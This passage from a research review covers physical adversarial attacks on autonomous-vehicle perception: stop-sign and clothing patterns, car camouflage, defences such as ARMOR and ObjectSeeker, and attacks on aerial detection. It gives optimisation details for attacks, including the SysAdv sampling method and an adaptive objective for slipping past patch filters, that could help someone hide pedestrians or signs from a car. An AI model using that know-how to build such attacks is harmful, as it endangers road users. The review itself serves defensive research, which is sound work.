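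Jia and colleagues tested track hijacking on 20 clips of street video by editing a patch into the images. Fooling the detector for two or three frames was enough on average. When they attacked three frames in a row, hijacking succeeded nearly every time, whereas hiding the object succeeded in at most 25% of cases. With typical settings, the real object would disappear from the list of tracked objects for only 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The false track could last two seconds, so making a parked car appear to pull out seems more likely to affect driving than making the car ahead disappear.

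### Other sensors and a cautious planner

LiDAR or radar may detect an object that the camera has missed, unless the attack works on them too. The MSF-ADV traffic cone, for example, evaded both the camera and LiDAR. A tracker or planner can't correct an error that is present in every frame from every sensor.

The planner can also compensate for uncertainty by slowing down. In Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), a spokesperson for the robotaxi company Cruise said that its cars erred on the side of caution when unsure of the safest path, and that this sometimes led to long stops. This caution protects a pedestrian whom the car detects only intermittently. It also makes creation attacks easier, since an attacker may only need to make the car unsure. The stereo-camera attack, for example, triggered emergency braking in half a second.

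The effect of a perception error on driving is harder to trace in newer end-to-end systems. *AD²* (2026) notes that the parts of these systems exchange learned features, which people can't check as easily as a list of bounding boxes. Errors can also build up during a closed-loop test. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* criticises tests of isolated models because a driving agent also uses other inputs and processes the model's predictions further.

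### Published attacks in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. For five combinations of attack and detector, including the RP2 sticker attack on YOLOv2, they printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the detector missed them at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In each frame, the software randomly removed the stop sign from the car's list of detected objects at the rate measured for that distance.

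The attacks hid the sign in 45% of frames on average, but none of them caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They worked mainly at long range, so the car detected the sign before it had to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one of the attacks YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

Some of the attacks' apparent success at long range came from the detector missing distant signs anyway. RP2's success rate averaged 71% over nine distance bands. In the five farthest bands, YOLOv2 did not detect even an unaltered stop sign, so the attack's success rate was bound to be about 100%.

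The absence of violations also depends on how the researchers modelled the car. Removing detections at random treats frames as independent, but real misses tend to come in consecutive frames, which a tracker is less likely to bridge. The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. In a further test at 35 mph with YOLOv5, one of the original attacks caused violations in up to half of runs when the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², but in none when it braked at 6 m/s². Gentle braking from that speed takes about 36 metres, and at that distance the attack hid the sign completely. Hard braking takes about 20 metres, and at that distance the attack hid the sign in at most 12% of frames. But YOLOv5 detected a plain sign in only about a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so a gently braking car might sometimes have overrun the sign even without the attack.

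Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to suit the way a car approaches a sign. Earlier attacks gave every size of the sign in the image equal weight during optimisation. But the sign's size in pixels is

s = f·L/D

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, L the real size of the sign and D its distance. At constant speed, the time the sign spends near size s is proportional to 1/s². A sign therefore stays near 25 pixels four times as long as it stays near 50. The new method, SysAdv, samples sizes in this proportion. It also ignores distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector cannot yet find a plain sign.

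With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. Changing only the sampling raised it to 20%, and changing only the range of distances raised it to 28%. Speed still mattered. Against YOLOv5, the new attack succeeded in every run at 35 mph, but in only 10% at 25 mph, even with an extra smoothness penalty. A slower car can wait to brake until it is closer, where the attacks are weakest.

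The researchers also tested the adversarial T-shirt from 2020 by adding its pattern to real videos of a pedestrian. Each cell in the table shows the collision rate with the original pattern, followed by the rate with the redesigned pattern.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% / 50% | 50% / 100% | 80% / 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 0% / 70% | 10% / 80% | 60% / 90% |

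The average collision rate was 47% with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. The published stop-sign attacks failed in the main test, but at least one published clothing attack could cause collisions in the same kind of simulation. The comparison didn't include an ordinary shirt, which matters most for YOLOv2 because it performed poorly on distant signs. The simulated car also relied on a camera alone, and the attackers knew the detector's internals. The results suggest that clothing could endanger a pedestrian, but they don't show how often a modern car with several kinds of sensor would collide.

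### Commercial cars that remember signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such success was typical. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 or 2024 and tried RP2 and two other attacks designed to hide signs. The cars' software was secret, so they computed each attack on two publicly available detectors. With stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, there were 30 combinations in total.

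Only two combinations worked, each in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car model, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers' transfer tests. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but fooled none of these four cars.

The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and judged success by the sign display on the dashboard. They did not test whether the cars would brake. At 5 mph, a car also has far more time to detect a sign than it would in normal traffic.

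The researchers think the cars' memory may explain part of the attacks' low success rate. To test this, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas a normal tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

If a car remembers a sign after one detection, hiding the sign becomes harder and faking one becomes easier. Suppose that the approach consists of m intervals, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that the attack succeeds in interval i with probability fᵢ. In simplified form, the chances of success over the whole approach are

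hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

creation = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five intervals and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and a creation attack in 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to their own measurements, RP2 succeeded in 57% of frames but only 7% of approaches, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The attack worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and one stretch where the attack is weak is enough for the car to detect and memorise the sign. The formulas again assume that successes in different intervals are independent, so they may underestimate hiding attacks whose successes are correlated.

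But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. The attacks' poor transfer to unfamiliar software may have mattered at least as much. This kind of memory would also help less with pedestrians than with signs, because pedestrians move and their last known positions are soon out of date.

### Two pedestrians and a false stop sign

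*Dynamic Deception*, the February 2026 study in CARLA, tested a creation attack carried by pedestrians. The researchers hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and printed the picture on the pedestrians' shirts. They computed the pattern using YOLOv5, which reported a stop sign in 33% of test images with the altered flower and 0.7% of those with the plain one.

They then tested the shirts on Simlingo, a 2025 driving agent that uses a language model to interpret camera images. They chose it because, of the 27 agents they considered, only Simlingo stopped properly at stop signs and kept driving when there was no sign. They ran the test at a simulated junction after removing its own stop sign.

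Either one pedestrian carried the whole pattern, or two carried half each and stood slightly staggered so that the halves lined up in the car's camera view. In the walking tests, the pedestrians moved along the pavement at the car's speed and stopped before the junction. A run counted as a success only if the car stopped completely and the agent attributed the stop to a stop sign. The table shows successes out of ten runs.

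| Shirts | One, standing | One, walking | Two, standing | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain camellia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Adversarial camellia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A single pedestrian never stopped the car, and neither did two who stood still. The pattern's size was part of the reason, since enlarging a single pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a real stop sign made the attack work. Two people walking with the car kept a larger pattern in view for longer, which slowed the car before it reached the junction and made a full stop more likely.

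The number of false detections alone did not determine whether the car stopped. The agent falsely detected an average of 26 stop signs per run when the two pedestrians stood still and 22 when they walked, but the car stopped only when they walked. Counting only model-level errors would wrongly suggest that the stationary pedestrians had the greater effect on driving.

The evidence that the adversarial pattern itself matters is weak. The plain flower stopped the car in three of ten runs and the adversarial one in five, a difference that could easily be chance. With the walking pair, the agent also reported more stop signs for every pedestrian with the plain flower (26) than with the adversarial one (14). The flower's resemblance to a stop sign, together with two people moving beside the road, may explain much of the effect.

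The study criticises the earlier clothing attack that made the Transfuser agent speed up and hit pedestrians. In that test, the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road facing the car, so the pattern appeared unrealistically large in the image. The pedestrian also stayed still as the car approached, which made the pattern more effective than it would be on a moving person.

This is a fair objection to treating the Transfuser result as typical of ordinary traffic. But people do sometimes stand in the road, and a car that accelerates towards them is more dangerous than one that stops unnecessarily. The new experiment can't show that the older attack would fail in a more realistic setting, because it used a different agent and a pattern with the opposite aim. Its own scenario is also demanding, because two people have to match the car's speed and stay aligned with its camera, which is feasible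 only when the car is moving slowly.

### Incidents on public roads

There appears to be no documented case of anyone maliciously using an optimised adversarial object against a self-driving car on a public road. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes the closest case, in which the content creator Jason Carr made Waymo cars stop by wearing a T-shirt with an ordinary picture of a stop sign on it. It records no actual harm.

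According to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*, some viewers objected that the car had simply stopped for a pedestrian. Carr then repeated the test from the footpath. The car had also driven on when he hid the shirt, which suggests that the picture on it made a difference. Carscoops reports that Carr guessed the car had mistaken him for a construction worker with a stop sign. If so, the car was behaving as it normally should, since it has to obey people who direct traffic.

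People have also exploited robotaxis' caution without using an adversarial pattern. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who stood in front of a Waymo to keep it from driving away with its passenger. Someone who only wants to stop a car therefore has little reason to compute such a pattern. A hiding attack, however, could make a car hit someone it would otherwise have avoided.

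The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Robotaxis sometimes stop for no obvious reason, so a successful creation attack could pass for an ordinary fault. After a collision, investigators might find that the car had missed a pedestrian, but they might not trace the error to her clothing or a nearby object unless they tested those items.

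## Defences and how well they hold

A tracker or a cautious planner protects a car from some attacks, although neither is designed to. Most of the defences that researchers have designed against attacks belong to four groups: training the detector on attacked examples, masking suspicious parts of the image, certified methods that guarantee a result for patches up to a set size, and checks that the scene is consistent over time or between sensors. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri classify 115 of the 237 papers they reviewed as work on defence, but only 33 of these are specific to autonomous systems such as cars and robots, and the rest come from general computer vision.

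### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a filter scores each part of an image for how much it resembles an adversarial patch, and blanks out anything above 0.5. A pattern computed against the detector alone might lower a person's confidence score to 0.1 but score 0.9 on the filter. The filter removes it, and the detector finds the person again. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead minimise

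detector's confidence + λ · filter's score

where λ sets how much the filter counts. The new pattern might give 0.3 for the detector and 0.4 for the filter. It is a weaker attack on the detector, but both numbers are below 0.5, so the filter leaves the pattern alone and the detector misses the person.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes defences without a formal guarantee as easy to compromise once the attacker knows how they work. A test that uses only existing attack patterns can't reveal this weakness, so a defence that has passed only such a test is unproven. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, object that adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence, may be too demanding to carry out against a real-time system. That may be true while a car's software stays secret, but a manufacturer can't count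 on secrecy for the life of the car.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct boxes, to the detector's training data. In its full form, it looks for the weights θ that give

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y the correct boxes, δ the attacker's change and L the detector's error. The inner step finds the most harmful change for the current weights, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. Repeating the inner step takes a lot of computation, and *IPG* (2025) notes that a patch can appear in so many places in a detection image that computing a new one at every training step is impractical. Accuracy on unattacked images can also fall. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier method made a detector lose 36% of its mAP on these images.

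Lyu and colleagues tested retraining as a defence against BEVCA, their camouflage for bird's-eye-view detectors. They retrained the models on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car, recorded with different camera settings from those in the test. BEVFormer's average precision for that car rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost the 0.618 it reaches for a plain car. But the small version of BEVFormer regained less than half of the precision it had lost, and the smallest regained about a quarter.

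However, the test used the same texture as the retraining. Lyu and colleagues do not report computing a new texture against the retrained models, which may have only learned to associate this particular pattern with cars. They also give no score for the retrained models on plain cars. The experiment shows that a manufacturer with a copy of a texture can train its model to recognise it. That is useful after an attack, but it gives little evidence of how the model would handle a different texture.

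ARMOR avoids this dependence on a known pattern by training with random ones. It is designed to detect cars seen from above that have an adversarial patch on the roof. The first of its three training phases is ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site. In the second, the software blacks out everything outside the cars' boxes and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car, so that the detector has to rely on the rest of the car. The third adds the original images back, because a detector trained only on blacked-out backgrounds produces many false detections in normal scenes.

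The researchers fine-tuned YOLOv3 on 780 images from a fixed camera above a side street and tested it on 63 others. They also tested the method on video from a drone over a car park. In the defence-aware attack, the attacker knows the method and has the defended model's weights. The table gives the average confidence score for the real cars.

| Test | Undefended | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
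| Side street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, patch made for the undefended model | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street, defence-aware patch | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Drone, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone, defence-aware patch | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Side street, printed patch made for the undefended model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

ARMOR's lead is convincing. On the side street, the other defences, including image compression and patch masking, scored no more than 0.30 in the defence-aware test, even though their test was easier. The patch used against them was made for the underlying fine-tuned model and did not account for their filters.

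ARMOR's protection is limited in absolute terms. When Wang and colleagues varied the defence-aware attack, the strongest version lowered ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold of 0.5. ARMOR also had a confidence of only 0.65 on motion-blurred images without a patch, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning, a substantial drawback for a camera on a moving car.

The same experiment shows why average precision can be a poor measure of a defence. Under the defence-aware attack, the fine-tuned model kept an average precision of 0.95 even though its mean confidence was only 0.14. The cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the image, but a system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would have discarded most of them.

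Tu and colleagues successfully retrained a LiDAR detector with random rooftop shapes, which supports training on random clutter. But both defences prepare a detector for something added to part of a car. Neither study tested a full-body texture, which leaves the detector no normal paint to rely on.

### Finding and masking the pattern

A masking defence searches the image for regions that look adversarial, for example because their colours change unusually sharply or a trained network recognises them as patches. It then blanks out or smooths those regions and runs the detector on the resulting image. The defence assumes that the adversarial pattern looks different from its surroundings and leaves enough of the object visible to be detected.

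*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, nine of them without a formal guarantee, using 94 kinds of patch on photos of people. Without a defence, average precision for people was 31% across 11 detectors. The three best masking methods, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to 76% or 77%. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in the 71 milliseconds NutNet takes to process an image, and more than 400 metres in the roughly 30 seconds PAD takes.

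The defences worked less well against unfamiliar patterns. Against AdvCloak, a clothing pattern that is not in the benchmark's collection, average precision was 4% with a method called SAC and 52% with NAPGuard. Retraining both on that collection raised average precision to 71% and 73%, so training on a broad collection of examples helps even against patterns outside it.

In the adaptive tests, attackers easily bypassed SAC, while PAD held up relatively well. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes the gradients hard to compute. This protection is fragile, because an attacker may be able to approximate the gradients or search without them. PAD did badly in the ARMOR study, where the roof patches were smooth. In one example it located only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had covered.

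A masking defence can itself hide a pedestrian. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away, PAD sometimes misidentified the people as patches and removed them. Adversarial clothes could cause the same problem, because a filter that correctly detects a pattern covering the whole body would blank out the whole person. A system could treat a large blank region in its path as an unknown obstacle, but then it would also have to brake for every false alarm.

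Simple filters that process the whole image avoid this problem but don't stop a strong camouflage. Lyu and colleagues found that heavy JPEG compression lowered BEVFormer's average precision for the BEVCA car from 0.191 to 0.113, which helped the attacker. The heaviest blurring raised average precision only to 0.283. Image filters can't correct a point cloud from an oddly shaped object, because there is no pattern to remove.

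### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which applies certified defence to image classifiers, defines the guarantee as a lower limit on performance that holds for every possible attack within a stated set of patches. This includes adaptive attacks, so the guarantee does not depend on predicting what an attacker might try. The proof does not cover attacks outside the stated set.

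*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides such a guarantee for hiding attacks on camera detectors. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line it hides one side and then the other, which gives 120 partly hidden images, and it runs an ordinary detector on each. If a patch lies entirely to the left of some line, hiding the left side removes every adversarial pixel, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds on the right. ObjectSeeker adds the boxes found in the partly hidden images to those from the full image and merges duplicates.

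The researchers certify an object if, for every allowed patch position, at least one image without adversarial pixels still produces a good enough box. With a single square patch covering 1% of the image, they could certify 59–68% of objects in VOC, a collection of everyday photos, if the patch was far from the object. If the patch could lie on the object, the share fell to 18–23%. In COCO, whose objects are often smaller, it was 12–16%.

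The defence lowered average precision on unattacked images by about one percentage point. The 120 extra detector runs require much more computation, although Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images a second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. A robotaxi would need to do this computation for each of its cameras. The guarantee is also loose, because a box counts if it has the right class and covers any part of the object. A box around the entire image would qualify, but a planner could not use it to locate a pedestrian.

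*DetectorGuard* (2021), the first defence with a proof against patches that hide objects, raises an alert instead of correcting the detector's bounding boxes. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, it gave false alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of unattacked photos. At 10 frames a second, even the lower rate would mean a false alert about every seven seconds.

### Why a small-patch guarantee does not cover an outfit

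A patch covering 1% of a nuScenes image has 14,400 pixels. A pedestrian 30 metres away covers only about 1,200, so a complete adversarial outfit is much smaller than the patch in the certificate. The guarantee still fails, because it requires some of the person to remain visible after a mask has removed every adversarial pixel, and a complete outfit covers the person.

To detect someone in a patterned shirt and trousers, ObjectSeeker would need a line that separates the head from the clothes. At 30 metres the head is about 9 pixels high and the horizontal lines are 29 pixels apart, so usually no line falls in the right place. Even if one did, the detector would have to recognise a person from a few pixels of head. On a fully painted car, the windows and wheels lie between painted panels, so no straight line can separate them from the paint.

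Multiple patches are also difficult to defend against. Xiang and colleagues certified 5% of objects against two patches, each half the size of the original, when the patches could lie on the object. They tested only 200 photos and a sample of the possible patch positions. The method is better suited to a single patterned object beside the road, since its results for patches far from the object hardly changed when the patch grew to 10% of the image. But it protects a detector that works on one image, whereas SABER's roadside objects attack models that combine images from several cameras.

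### Checks across time and between sensors

A consistency check compares a detection with other evidence about the same scene. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) tests whether each detected object is consistent with earlier LiDAR scans. The researchers inserted a false car about 8 metres ahead in each of 362 frames, and the check recognised such cars with an accuracy above 98%. The method relies on false objects appearing suddenly. A poster on the road does not, because it is there in every frame and moves through the image as a real object would. The check also cannot detect an attack that hides an object from the start, because there is no detection to compare with earlier scans.

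PercepGuard checks whether a bounding box moves and changes shape as its class should. It might flag a pedestrian that the detector has labelled as a car. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that small shifts in a box are harder for such checks to detect but can still corrupt the predicted path.

AD² detects attacks directly from camera images. Its network compares two successive frames from three overlapping cameras, then labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference, or false objects added to the image file. Sahu and colleagues report that it outperforms existing detection methods in CARLA and needs little computation. However, all three attacks alter the images after the light has left the scene. A painted car is part of the scene, and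 overlapping cameras record the same paint, so there may be no inconsistency to find.

Comparing camera and LiDAR detections is more promising against attacks that use paint or clothing, but not against shapes that fool both sensors, such as the MSF-ADV cone. Khan and colleagues note that the field lacks defences that account for consistency between sensors. Such a defence would have to tolerate ordinary disagreements, for instance in fog or at long range, so that the car doesn't brake for each one.

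The natural adaptive attack on any consistency check is to make the evidence agree. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes this attack for cars that share maps of occupied space. An attacker who knows that the system compares the maps sends a false one that matches the others, so the comparison no longer stops the attack.

### Defences tested on pedestrians

The certified methods come closest to a test on pedestrians in driving scenes. The tests of DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker both include KITTI, a dataset of street images with pedestrians and cyclists. But the certificates cover small patches, not patterns printed on clothes. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark focuses on people, but it uses everyday photos and flat patches, and they leave patterns printed on clothes or cars to future work.

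AD² was developed for complete driving systems, and its simulated route penalises collisions with pedestrians. But the attacks target the cameras, and nobody in the scene wears or carries an adversarial object. ARMOR and the retraining against BEVCA protect only cars. None of these studies tested whether a car with one of these defences would detect a pedestrian in adversarial clothing early enough to brake. ARMOR's training would be fairly easy to try on pedestrians, because it needs only the bounding boxes that driving datasets already contain.

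## Why most attacks target cars

Most attacks that researchers compute with differentiable rendering and test on driving software target cars. In the wider literature on hiding things from cameras, people are at least as common a target. Attacks on pedestrians as a self-driving car would see them are rare.

### What the surveys count

The evidence for a focus on cars comes mainly from *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a version of their survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering. They reviewed 28 works and classed 24 as attacks, three as surveys and one as a paper on metrics. In the first version, from November 2024, they write that most attacks are limited to ground-based targets (objects seen from street level rather than from the air or space), mostly cars and a few pedestrians. The matching passage in the 2025 version mentions only cars.

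The table gives their counts. One attack can have several goals, so the goals add up to 47.

| Attacker's goal | Works | What the attacker changes | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 18 | Texture | 15 |
| Missed or faulty detection | 17 | Shape | 7 |
| Lower confidence | 10 | Position or pose | 5 |
| Wrong depth | 1 | Lighting | 2 |
| Wrong motion | 1 | Sensor | 1 |

This sample of 24 attacks is small, and three entries don't belong in it. Two are general papers from 2016, three years before the first attacks of this kind according to the survey, and one is a review from 2019. Of the remaining 21, about nine put a texture or an object on a car, and most of the others involve everyday objects or faces. For pedestrians, Hull and colleagues cite only two works: a patterned "cloak" that Maesumi and colleagues designed in 2021, and 3D2Fool, whose pattern was optimised on cars.

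The sample also leaves out most clothing research, because many clothing attacks bend a flat pattern and don't need a differentiable renderer. Even AdvCaT, which models clothes in 3D, is not among the 28 works, though the survey cites it.

In *PADetBench*, a benchmark of physical attacks on camera detectors, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) list a broader selection, with more attacks on people (12) than on vehicles (seven) or traffic signs (three). They chose attacks that were representative and easy to reproduce, so this is not a random sample either. Still, the counts make it hard to argue that researchers have neglected people in general. Researchers have studied people mostly as seen by surveillance cameras, and cars mostly as seen by other cars.

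### Possible reasons

The intended use of an attack probably influences the choice of target more than the danger of a crash does. Someone who wants to avoid surveillance needs an adversarial shirt, while an army may want to hide both soldiers and vehicles. Yan and colleagues, for example, present their clothing as protection for military personnel. The danger of a crash is a reason to study driving systems, and Hull and colleagues note that much of the research they reviewed concerns autonomous driving. But it is a poor reason to target cars rather than pedestrians, who don't have a car's bodywork to protect them. The link between intended use and target is an inference, since none of these researchers says it explains why some attacks target cars and others target people.

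CARLA's ready-made cars may also be a reason, although the simulator supplies pedestrians too. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, lists 16 animated vehicles and 50 animated pedestrians. *SynDrone* (2023), which describes a drone dataset made with CARLA, lists 24 cars, six trucks, four motorbikes, three bicycles and 41 pedestrians in a later version. There are few two-wheelers, but researchers could still study attacks on them, because many car studies use only one 3D model.

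Ease of repainting may have mattered more than the number of models. The vehicles in that library have adjustable colours, while the pedestrians come in a variety of ready-made clothes. The *PADetBench* software lets researchers change the surface of both, so if repainting pedestrians was an obstacle, it is now a smaller one.

The best-supported explanation is that cars are rigid. A renderer needs only six numbers to place a car in a scene, three for position and three for rotation. The SMPL body model also has 23 joints with three numbers each, which adds 69 numbers, not counting the movement of clothing. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, which covers 69 papers, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) observe that early work mostly used rigid or flat objects and ignored things like clothes. They also point out that people vary in appearance, unlike stop signs.

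Maesumi and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem. Their initial body meshes were too coarse to hold a useful pattern, so they had to divide the surface more finely, according to Hull and colleagues. Their cloak then worked best when it covered both chest and legs and the person faced the camera. Such difficulties can delay research but evidently don't prevent it, since the thermal coat from Zhu and colleagues and the animated pedestrians in *MotionPatch* both depend on 3D models of people.

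The availability of public driving datasets is a weak explanation for the focus on cars. *PADetBench* describes datasets such as KITTI as ill-suited to physical attacks, because the images are fixed and a physical attack has to change the object before the camera records it. KITTI also contains pedestrians and cyclists, so using it does not require targeting cars. The explanation is more plausible for LiDAR, where software can add simulated points to a recorded scan. Tu and colleagues added rooftop objects to more than 13,000 KITTI cars this way. Even for LiDAR, data availability is only a possible motive, and the surveys do not mention it.

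Once a line of research exists, habit seems to strongly influence what researchers target. Hull and colleagues point out that FCA used an Audi e-Tron and DTA a Tesla Model 3, and that the DTA team kept the same Tesla for ACTIVE. Later researchers have repeatedly used an Audi or a Tesla, both in simulation and as toy cars. Keeping the same car body makes it easier to compare a new texture with old ones. It also avoids making a new UV map, which takes skill in 3D modelling and fits only the object it was made for. This would explain why researchers keep targeting cars, but not why they started. Clothing research also has standard attacks for comparison, such as AdvPatch and AdvTexture.

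Covering a real car is expensive, and a printed shirt costs far less, which favors attacks on pedestrians. But a toy car on a turntable is a convenient stand-in for a real car, while a doll is a much worse stand-in for someone walking in loose clothes. Hull and colleagues found that real-world tests of full-coverage camouflage used only small-scale models.

Ethical limits on involving people are the explanation with the least direct evidence. Researchers can recruit volunteers for tests with a camera. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which 15 men and 15 women wore adversarial face masks, which lowered a face recognition system's performance from 75% to about 5%. But few review boards are likely to let researchers drive a car towards a volunteer if the test relies on the car's own braking. That could explain the lack of tests with moving cars, but not the lack of simulated tests,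 in which nobody is at risk.

### Objects seen from above

Street-level cars have also received more attention than cars seen from the air. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patterns on car roofs. They described earlier physical attacks as overwhelmingly ground-based. They knew of two teams that had worked on aerial attacks, and neither had printed its patterns.

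A camera overhead sees mainly the car's roof, which is nearly flat, so an attacker can replace a full-body texture with a single sheet. The main difficulty is that targets cover few pixels. The table estimates the pixel counts for a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres and a person who fills a half-metre square from overhead. The two aerial resolutions come from studies described below.

| View | Car | Person |
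|---|---|---|
| nuScenes camera, 30 m away | 3,900 (from behind) | 1,200 |
| From overhead, 5.6 cm per pixel | 2,600 | 80 |
| From overhead, 12.5 cm per pixel | 520 | 16 |

Sixteen pixels are too few to show a pattern on a shirt, so researchers working on overhead images have a stronger reason to target vehicles than those working on driving. A sideways-facing camera on a low-flying drone, as in Yan and colleagues' study, captures much more of a person.

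Du and colleagues photographed cars from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. These street and car-park scenes appear to be the ones later used to test the ARMOR defence. In edited images of the street, an optimised roof sheet lowered YOLOv3's confidence in a car by 71% on average, compared with 29% for a random pattern. Optimised strips on the ground around the car lowered it by 81%, compared with 22% for random strips.

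The order changed when the team printed the patterns. In the street, the roof sheet cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal, while the strips cut it to 43% for one car and 75% for another. In the car park, the roof sheet cut it to between 21% and 75%, depending on the car. These effects are substantial, but the team did not test a printed random sheet for comparison, so some of the drop may come from having any sheet on the roof. Aviation approval and staff availability also limited how many conditions the team could test.

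The missing control matters because random patterns can also reduce detection accuracy substantially. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) ran a similar digital experiment. YOLOv3's mAP was 56% without any pattern, 20% with a random roof patch and 6% with an optimised one. Their physical results are the figures that Du and colleagues published five years earlier, so they add no new evidence about printed patterns.

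The atmosphere is another difference, and so far researchers have mostly simulated it. Both teams tried computing patches with artificial rain, snow and fog, and both concluded that this did not help, because the patches lowered the detector's confidence less. But Woo and Lee's weather-trained patches gave a slightly lower mAP in all three layouts, at 4% instead of 6% for the one on the roof, so whether the training helped depends on the measure. Pictures taken from 40 or 60 metres also can't show what haze would do to a pattern seen from a satellite, because there is very little air between the camera and the patch.

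Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, brought differentiable rendering to this problem. They worked at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, where the roof sheet from Du and colleagues would measure about 10 by 7 pixels, and so they altered the whole vehicle. Their success rate is

(vehicles newly missed − vehicles newly found) / vehicles found before the attack

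If a detector finds 100 vehicles, then misses 50 of them but finds 10 it had missed before, the rate is 40%. Subtracting the new finds is sensible because any change to an image can flip some detections by chance.

In images from Blender, a realistic renderer not used in the optimisation, an unrestricted texture achieved 70%. Keeping the windows clear reduced this to 44%. A much more practical design, with clear windows and large blocks in a few fixed colours, did about as well at 45%, compared with 20% for random blocks. Reshaping the bodywork achieved 79%, but deformed the car too much to be practical. The detectors were both trained and tested on synthetic images. On real photographs their average precision was 50–63%, against more than 80% for detectors trained on real ones, so they may have been unusually easy to fool.

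The most careful aerial study so far is also the least encouraging for an attacker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how much of a pattern survives the view from a drone:

texels per pixel = R · g / s

R is the number of texels across the patch, g is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and s is the width of the patch. For 256 texels across 2 metres, at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, the result is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7 texels per pixel. The camera therefore records the patch as about 36 pixels wide and loses any finer printed detail.

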